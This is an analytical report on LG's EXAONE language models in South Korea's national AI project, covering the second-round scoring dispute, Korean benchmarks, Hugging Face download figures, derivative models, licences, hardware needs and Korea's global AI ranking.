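The ministry divided each index score by four, which reduced Motif's lead over LG to 4.1 points. LG outscored Motif by 2.4 points with the experts, 2.9 with the start-up heads, 1.9 with the public and 0.1 on the NIA test, and finished 3.2 points ahead overall.

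Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, questioned whether the conversion made a large technical gap look small. They also pointed out that 60 of the 100 points depend heavily on qualitative judgement. The second point seems stronger, because even after the conversion, the gap between the best and worst teams was larger on the index than on any of the other four components.

The user ratings determined which team was eliminated. Without those 25 points, LG would have come last with 50.1, behind SK Telecom (51.5), Motif (51.7) and Upstage (51.8). Without the expert marks, Motif would still have finished last. Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) reports that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the ministry's briefing that the public's ratings had not affected the outcome. This is true of the public's ten points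 alone, since LG would still have beaten Motif by 1.3 without them, but not of the two user panels combined.

LG's total fell by 21.2 points between the rounds, mostly because the marking changed. Benchmarks account for 13 points of the fall. The ministry had replaced familiar tests with an index on which even Motif, the best of the four teams, earned less than half the available points. User evaluations account for another 6.1 points, after the ministry switched to ratings on a fixed scale from one to five. The fall therefore does not mean that K-EXAONE 2.0 was worse than K-EXAONE, and it was clearly better on the index.

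Still, LG had tripled the size of its model and gone from first to last on benchmarks among the Korean teams. Woohyung Lim, who had called the enlargement a necessary technical step, told 박 that small models alone could not close the gap with the largest foreign companies. He said LG aimed to equal or beat their models at the same size. This reasonably explains why LG might accept a modest gain for one round, but not why Motif and Upstage did better with less than half as many parameters. LG will need a much better result from the enlarged model to justify the choice.

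### The dispute over Motif's elimination

Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called Motif's last place "baffling". They objected that people in the user tests knew whose model they were rating, and that nobody outside the tests knew what tasks those users had tried. Motif also objected to its result, arguing that the public might favour well-known companies over a start-up.

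The ratings give only limited support to brand recognition as the explanation. On a scale from one to five, the public gave LG and SK Telecom an average of 3.8 each, Upstage 3.6 and Motif 2.9. Upstage, a start-up like Motif but probably better known, came close to the two big companies. The start-up heads, who are more likely than the public to know Motif, gave it an average of 2.8. If brand recognition were the main cause, the two panels would probably have differed more.

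The websites may matter more. Both panels used services that the teams had built around their models, and Motif is a very small company. A slow or awkward site could lower a good model's rating. That is fair if the government wants to know which team can deliver a usable product, but it makes the ratings weak evidence about open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the website. A blind test of all four models behind the same interface would have avoided both problems.

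The public panel was reasonably representative. The ministry selected its 200 members at random from about 1,400 applicants, within quotas for age and gender. But LG's first place with the panel means very little. Its ratings totaled 701 and SK Telecom's totaled 698, so the two would have tied if three people had each given LG one point less.

Kan and colleagues were more critical of the expert review, whose criteria they found opaque and favourable to large companies. The ministry did publish the scoring headings. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the ten experts gave up to 10 points for development strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for wider effects and planned contributions. The ministry dropped each team's highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest, which limits the influence of a single hostile or friendly judge. But an outsider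 can't tell from the headings what earns 12 points rather than 9 for "wider effects".

Han and Kim reported that LG was credited for its plans to work with international organisations and its system for assuring reliability. A start-up would find it hard to match either. Kan and colleagues had also heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, and found this odd because the project requires teams to publish their technology.

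The ministry argues that it was never trying to find the model with the highest benchmark score. Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, defended the weight on usability as serving the project's purpose (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). The project is meant to produce models that Korean companies and researchers will use, and a benchmark can miss faults that users notice within minutes. The ministry also maintained that it had settled the criteria with the four teams and that none had objected to the final plan (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*).

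The teams' agreement is good evidence against any suggestion that the ministry changed the rules to remove Motif, but it does little to address criticism of the tests themselves, since four teams can agree to a poor test. Ryu said the suspicion that Motif had trained for the index did not count against the team, because Artificial Analysis had looked for over-optimisation or memorisation at the ministry's request and found no evidence of either. The ministry also praised Motif 3 as the best model on the index from outside the United States and China.

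On 27 August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said an evaluation method designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit the pace of AI development, and promised to review it. Bae formerly led LG AI Research, and LG named Bae as its president in a December 2024 release. Motif's reported objections are about its index result and the user ratings, and do not mention Bae's former post. Kim Kyung-man said the ministry would examine Motif's formal appeal for unfairness in procedure and form, and decide within 15 days.

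The result matters for LG's next models because the ministry planned to give each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, up from 768, at a cost of about 40 billion won per team.

### What tests in Korean add

The NIA test is the government's most direct check on how well the models handle Korean, because the Intelligence Index is mostly in English. It also covers mathematics, knowledge, long texts, following instructions, reliability and safety. LG did relatively well on long texts and safety, as it had in its own tests, while SK Telecom was strong in knowledge and Korean.

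However, only 0.7 points separated the first and last teams. It is also unclear how the ministry converted raw totals into marks. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom (732.4 against 728.7) but received a lower mark, so the ministry must have weighted the subjects.

Rival companies' results help to check LG's scores on other Korean tests. *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026), a column by an adjunct professor at Sejong University, compares the scores that Korean developers separately measured for the same foreign models. On KMMLU-Pro, a test of Korean professional knowledge, LG measured 75.8 for GLM-5.1 and SK Telecom measured 76.5. For Qwen3.5, they measured 77.4 and 78.4. SK Telecom's similar results support LG's finding that Chinese models outperform its own K-EXAONE 2.0 in this area.

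SK Telecom's results also suggest that a Korean developer can lead on Korean material. The company reported a score of 91.6 for its A.X K2 on CLIcK, the test of Korean language and culture, and measured GLM-5.1 at 88.8. In LG's model card, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored below GLM-5.1 on that test. The A.X K2 score is self-reported, but it is more credible because LG measured GLM-5.1 at nearly the same level as SK Telecom did, 88.7.

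### The Seoul National University benchmark

Researchers at Seoul National University published a broader test of Korean in October 2026, with 9,396 questions in seven areas. They tested five Korean families of models, including EXAONE 4.0, and foreign models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A foreign model came first in every area, according to 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The gaps below are differences between the two best scores:

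| Area | Best Korean model | Best foreign model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 95.41 (Kakao) | 99.12 (Claude) | 3.71 |
| Advanced science | 88.52 (Kakao) | 97.77 (GPT) | 9.25 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 82.18 (SK Telecom) | 96.29 (GPT) | 14.11 |
| Commonsense and context | 69.77 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 93.37 (Claude) | 23.60 |
| Literary context | 86.65 (KT) | 98.76 (Claude) | 12.11 |
| Understanding emotion | 61.06 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 79.23 (Claude) | 18.17 |
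| Following instructions | 76.58 (Kakao) | 85.02 (Gemma 4) | 8.44 |

EXAONE led the Korean models in commonsense and emotion, which are also the areas where Korean models were furthest behind. Its first places may therefore owe more to weak domestic competition than to any special strength. The lag is also awkward because a Korean developer might be expected to do better in these areas, which depend on knowing how Koreans speak and behave, than in science, which is much the same in every language.

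The comparison is uneven because EXAONE 4.0 is a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, while the foreign models are much newer and the leading ones are commercial systems. The study did not test K-EXAONE or K-EXAONE 2.0, so it can't show how far LG's current models trail in Korean.

Two other results suggest that age and size may not explain the whole gap. Gemma 4, the open-weight Google model that came first in following instructions, has 31 billion parameters, slightly fewer than EXAONE 4.0. And LG's own scores on KMMLU-Pro rose by less than two points from EXAONE 4.0 to K-EXAONE 2.0, which is more than 20 times as large. KMMLU-Pro tests professional knowledge rather than common sense, but LG's newer models have not improved on every Korean task as quickly as they have at programming.

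A model may also score low in Korean because it lacks a fact about Korea, or because it knows the fact but fails to use it. *KLEAR* (2026) can help distinguish these causes. It asks eight models, including K-EXAONE, 287 questions, first without help, then with three background facts, and finally with added statements about how such facts relate. The test's developers wrote this material without seeing the questions. If the facts alone correct a model's answer, the model probably lacked knowledge, which LG could supply with more Korean training data or a search tool. If the model still fails with all the help, more facts are unlikely to be enough.

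### The university entrance exam

Unlike most benchmarks, South Korea's university entrance exam has new questions each year, so a model tested soon after the exam can't have learned the answers in training. The exam is also in Korean, and Koreans know what a good score means.

A public dashboard of AI results on the November 2026 exam, which is written in Korean for Korean students, covers foreign and Korean models, including LG's. Edaily's *AI도 수능 봤다”…오픈AI·구글 450점 만점, 한국 AI 성적은?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Google's models both scored the maximum of 450. LG's models could therefore at best tie with them. Among free models, one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 438, according to Edaily's *무료 AI도 수능 438점”…중국 AI 선전, 국산 업스테이지는 수학 97점* (2026). A Korean model could beat it by at most 12 points.

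## Downloads, derivative models and opinion on Korea's standing

LG publishes EXAONE's weights on Hugging Face, the site where most developers get open-weight models. Qwen and DeepSeek are free there too, so downloads should give some idea of how often developers choose EXAONE over its rivals, although the site counts requests for files rather than people.

### What the download counter records

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one file that nearly every user needs, usually a small one called config.json. Large models consist of many files, and counting them all would inflate the total. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the count includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. A program that checks for updates whenever it starts can therefore add to the count without downloading the model again.

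Some of the requests don't come from users. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. The reply was that Hugging Face's own service, which runs a model for visitors to its page, also increased the count.

The download counter also misses some real use. UMass Unity's *LG* lists a copy of EXAONE 3.5 that a university computing cluster downloaded in April 2025 and keeps in a shared folder. That copy counts as one download no matter how many researchers use it. The counter also leaves out people who send requests to a hosting company's copy.

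The download count beside a model's name on Hugging Face covers only the last 30 days, as a reply in *Model download statistics* explains. The site keeps the all-time total in a separate field, but that total can also fall. A user who recorded it daily found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's total fell by almost 694,000 between 8 and 13 June 2026. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), Hugging Face staff called this a known issue.

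In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, written for a Hugging Face research group, yjernite advises researchers to allow for such errors, which also come from local caches, VPNs and the removal of spam. A 20% gap in downloads between two models probably means nothing, but a hundredfold gap is much harder to attribute to these errors.

### EXAONE's downloads

LG made its best-known claim about downloads in July 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 had passed 500,000 downloads in two weeks and then reached 550,000, which LG called the fastest rise for any Korean model. The later EXAONE figures below come from LG AI Research's Hugging Face pages, and those for Chinese models come from the user who tracked all-time totals.

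| Model | Downloads | Period | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 550,000 (LG's claim) | since release | late July 2025 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 29,900 | 30 days | 27 July 2026 |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | 20,200 | 30 days | 27 July 2026 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 228,000 | 30 days | 27 July 2026 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 1,610 | since release | August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0 million | all time | 13 June 2026 |
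| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10.8 million | all time | 13 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.0 million | all time | 13 June 2026 |

LG's claim works out to about 37,000 downloads a day. A year later, the same model was getting about 1,000 a day. The launch figure is therefore a poor guide to lasting use, though the drop doesn't show that the claim was wrong, since interest in any model fades once newer ones appear.

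The most downloaded EXAONE model on the July 2026 page was EXAONE 3.5, from December 2024. It accounted for about 86% of downloads across the nine models with counts there, and its 7.8-billion-parameter version alone accounted for 60%. Some of these downloads may come from programs that people set up long ago and never changed.

The 29,900 downloads for EXAONE 4.0 32B exclude LG's compressed copies, because Hugging Face counts each one separately. Mixpeek's *EXAONE-4.0-32B-AWQ*, a software vendor's listing from April 2026, reports 114,000 downloads a month for one of them. But that copy had only 12 likes, compared with 281 for the original in July. A few automated systems repeatedly downloading the same files would produce this pattern more easily than 114,000 interested people.

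Even with such copies included, EXAONE is far behind the Chinese models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 10.8 million downloads would average 900,000 a month if spread over a full year. That is 30 times the July count for EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is about the same size, and about six times the count with the compressed copy added. EXAONE 4.0 was a year old by then, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison.

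The gap is wider for K-EXAONE 2.0, which was new at the time. LG AI Research's August page shows 1,610 downloads for the main version and about 4,500 for all four versions. The same calculation gives DeepSeek V4 Pro at least 500,000 a month, more than 100 times as many. LG AI Research's model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, has shown a higher monthly figure of 3,334 for the main version, probably on another date, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

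### What people built from EXAONE

Derivative models take more effort than downloads, so they can be better evidence of interest. The best evidence comes from fine-tunes, which are models that somebody has trained further on new data. A quantised copy is the same model at lower precision, and mostly shows that somebody wanted to run it with less memory. A re-upload shows almost nothing. For example, manturster's copy of EXAONE-4.0-32B reproduces LG's model and documentation, and had 14 downloads in a month.

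Quantised copies came quickly. Hugging Face links derivatives to the original in a "model tree", and the page for mradermacher's quantised copy, *EXAONE-4.0-32B-i1-GGUF*, shows that the tree for EXAONE 4.0 32B had 18 derivatives by late July 2025. The copy had 728 downloads around the time LG was reporting 550,000 for the original. Hobbyists were probably a small part of LG's total, since they usually run compressed copies like this one.

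Fine-tunes are scarcer. In April 2026 the tree for the 1.2-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 listed six adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. The trees miss some work because they depend on what uploaders declare. For example, an adapter for Korean by the user kkh27, built on EXAONE 3.5, has no such information on its page.

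One of the six adapters turns a Korean sentence into a list of three to ten topic tags. Its maker, FloatDo, warns in *EXAONE-4.0-1.2B Tagger (Merged)* that the model sometimes adds other text, so a program using it should extract the list. The adapter, which had six downloads in a month, is a sensible use of a small model that handles Korean.

*EXAGIRL-7.8B-Instruct*, from a group called huggingface-KREW, adapts EXAONE 3.5 for role-play in Korean. Its training data includes conversations between romantic partners and others featuring a character called Exa. The group labels it a pre-release version that it has not yet trained properly. dlfp22's *Model Card for exaone-masking-lora-oversample-r4* describes a fine-tune of the 2.4-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.5.

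All four projects start from models with 7.8 billion parameters or fewer, and three start from EXAONE 3.5. They suggest that EXAONE has a modest following among people who need a small model for Korean, which fits the download figures. They only weakly support the larger claim LG makes for its newest models.

The most substantial derivative of a K-EXAONE model is a 4-bit quantised version of the first K-EXAONE, offered by the Korean chip company FuriosaAI, that runs on four of the company's accelerator cards. A Korean company can therefore run a Korean model on Korean chips, which has some value to a government that wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, regardless of how the model ranks.

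### Whether the licences held EXAONE back

LG's early licence terms gave businesses good reason to choose other models. The EXAONE 4.0 licence bars commercial use without a separate agreement. Under the *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, anyone who downloads the model accepts its terms. EXAONE 4.5 also came with a non-commercial licence.

LG had already relaxed its terms for EXAONE 4.0. Under the previous terms, LG had claimed ownership of the model's output, which would worry anyone who wanted to publish or build on it. LG dropped that claim and allowed educational use as well as research, but it also restricted the use of EXAONE to develop competing models.

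These conditions carry over to derivatives. *EXAONE-4.0-1.2B-W4A16*, a quantised copy by minjaechoi, states that its name must begin with "EXAONE", that a copy of the licence must accompany it, and that nobody may distribute it beyond research and education without LG's written agreement. A start-up could hardly build a product on those terms. LG directed commercial users to FriendliAI, which hosts the model, but their use would not appear as downloads.

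A revised EXAONE 4.0 was open-weight but far from open source. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the model's licence. The index also found no datasheet, the document in which developers describe their training data.

LG used a licence of its own for K-EXAONE too, then moved to the standard Apache 2.0 licence for K-EXAONE 2.0. 서 compared the terms for the four models in the second round of the national project:

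| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | Apache 2.0 | allowed |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Apache 2.0 | allowed |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | Upstage's own, adapted from Apache 2.0 | allowed, but derivatives must carry the Solar name |
| Motif 3 Beta (Motif) | Motif's own | only with Motif's written permission |

This is a point in LG's favour. Motif's model scored highest of the four on the Intelligence Index, but companies need permission to put it into a product. Even Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model that summer, has a restriction. Kan and colleagues report that a business selling access to models must negotiate with Moonshot if it makes over $20 million a year. K-EXAONE 2.0 has no such limit. K-EXAONE 2.5 is less open, as it is so far available only through LG's API.

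Still, the licence can't be the whole explanation for low uptake. EXAONE 3.5 is the most downloaded EXAONE despite its non-commercial licence, while K-EXAONE 2.0 has the most permissive licence and one of the lowest download counts. The two models differ enormously in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the licence's effect. LG could provide a better test by relicensing EXAONE 4.5, which a small company could run, under Apache 2.0.

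### The hardware K-EXAONE 2.0 needs

The model card gives instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 on two server nodes with eight Nvidia H200 processors each. At two bytes per parameter, the model's 750 billion parameters take up about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, more than the roughly 1,130 gigabytes that one node's eight H200s hold. An industry source said that a strong model may be of limited use if it costs too much to run, and few Korean start-ups will have 16 of these processors available.

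LG also published the model at lower precision. The 8-bit version takes about half the memory of the full version and should fit on one node, and a 4-bit version takes even less. In August, the 8-bit version had 1,280 downloads and the 4-bit version had 916, compared with 1,610 for the full version. These figures might suggest that memory is not the only obstacle, although even the 4-bit version is far too big for an ordinary workstation.

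Most developers run large models with vLLM or SGLang, two free programs. The official version of vLLM supported EXAONE 4.0, but K-EXAONE 2.0 needs LG's modified copies of both programs, which makes it harder to run. According to its model card, its output can also collapse on the newer B200 processors unless the user changes a setting.

EXAONE 4.5 had similar trouble despite its smaller size. A user on its Hugging Face discussion page reported that LG's modified vLLM would not build. *EXAONE-4.5-33B-MXFP4*, by haanjack, shrank the model from 64 to 20 gigabytes, but haanjack could not measure the loss of accuracy because the standard software did not yet support it. Fixing these software problems would cost LG less than training a better model.

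The main evidence against the hardware explanation is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters as K-EXAONE 2.0 and was downloaded millions of times. Developers and hosting companies evidently accept heavy hardware requirements for a model near the top of the rankings. K-EXAONE 2.0 is similarly demanding to run but scores lower than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which needs a small fraction of the memory. Its low score relative to its size is probably a bigger obstacle than either the licence or the hardware alone.

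### The notable-model lists

Korean coverage of EXAONE often cites a list of "notable AI models" kept by Epoch AI, an American non-profit research organisation. In July 2025 the list included both EXAONE 4.0 and EXAONE Deep. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* presented the selection of LG's models as a good sign for Korea's goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

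Epoch's list includes any model that meets at least one of several criteria, such as improving on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, being highly cited, being historically important or being very widely used. The list does not rank models, and a model can qualify through a record in a narrow field while being well behind the best general models.

Stanford University's annual AI Index uses Epoch's list to compare countries by how many notable models they produce, and a modest model counts as much as an outstanding one. EXAONE's place on the list is fair evidence that LG does research worth tracking, but it is little help in deciding whether to choose EXAONE over Qwen.

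### Korea's rank and EXAONE's part in it

In January 2026, LG had the highest-scoring Korean model on the Intelligence Index, so it was reasonable to treat Korea's standing and EXAONE's as the same. The foreign trade press was favourable. De Wet (2026), in *LG's MoE K-EXAONE dominates Korea's government AI talent search*, described K-EXAONE as far above the competition, meaning the other Korean teams, on common benchmarks and the government's safety checks.

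On 26 August, Artificial Analysis announced that South Korea had "once again secured a clear third place" behind the United States and China, Kim (2026) reported in *AAII*. The firm credited Korean talent, public investment and the incentives of the national project. It also pointed to newer model families from Trillion Labs and the telecoms company KT.

Money Today explained that the ranking reflects the number of competitive Korean developers and does not mean that any Korean model has caught up with the best American or Chinese ones. LG adds to that number as one of four Korean developers with scores above 30. But Motif's and Upstage's models scored higher, and without them Korea's best score would have been SK Telecom's 35 instead of 47.

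Korean politicians reached much the same conclusion about who deserved the credit. Lim Moon-young, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, singled out the two start-ups. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wanted support to go to the most innovative companies regardless of size. Neither gave LG the main credit, which is more telling because both had helped run Korea's AI policy and had an interest in calling it a success.

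In a post quoted by Money Today, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon applauded Korea's researchers and companies and wrote that "South Korea's AI is now competing properly with the world."

Ha went further and ranked Korea second in open-weight models, ahead of the United States. Kan and colleagues partly support this ranking. They found Motif 3 well ahead of the two best American open models at the time, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but they also note that open models are not the core business of either company. The strongest American developers mostly keep their weights private, which makes second place in this category easier to reach.

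Of these outside analysts, Kan and colleagues are the most enthusiastic about Korea but among the least impressed by LG. They call the country the clear leader in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a nation can build and run without foreign suppliers, and mention that LG was training language models before ChatGPT existed. But they write that the start-ups "significantly outperformed" the teams backed by Korea's big conglomerates. They estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, including experiments.

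That estimate weakens the case that EXAONE caused Korea's rise, since Motif got further without LG's resources. LG may have helped in ways that are hard to measure, such as by training researchers or giving the start-ups a strong rival, but none of these analysts offers evidence that it did.

The national ranking is based on an index that, as Edaily noted, can't fully reflect a model's cost or its stability in service. LG could have strengths in these areas that the ranking doesn't capture.

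The ranking could also change in LG's favour. Woohyung Lim told 황 in November that the laboratory was focusing on finishing an EXAONE model with frontier-level performance by January 2027.
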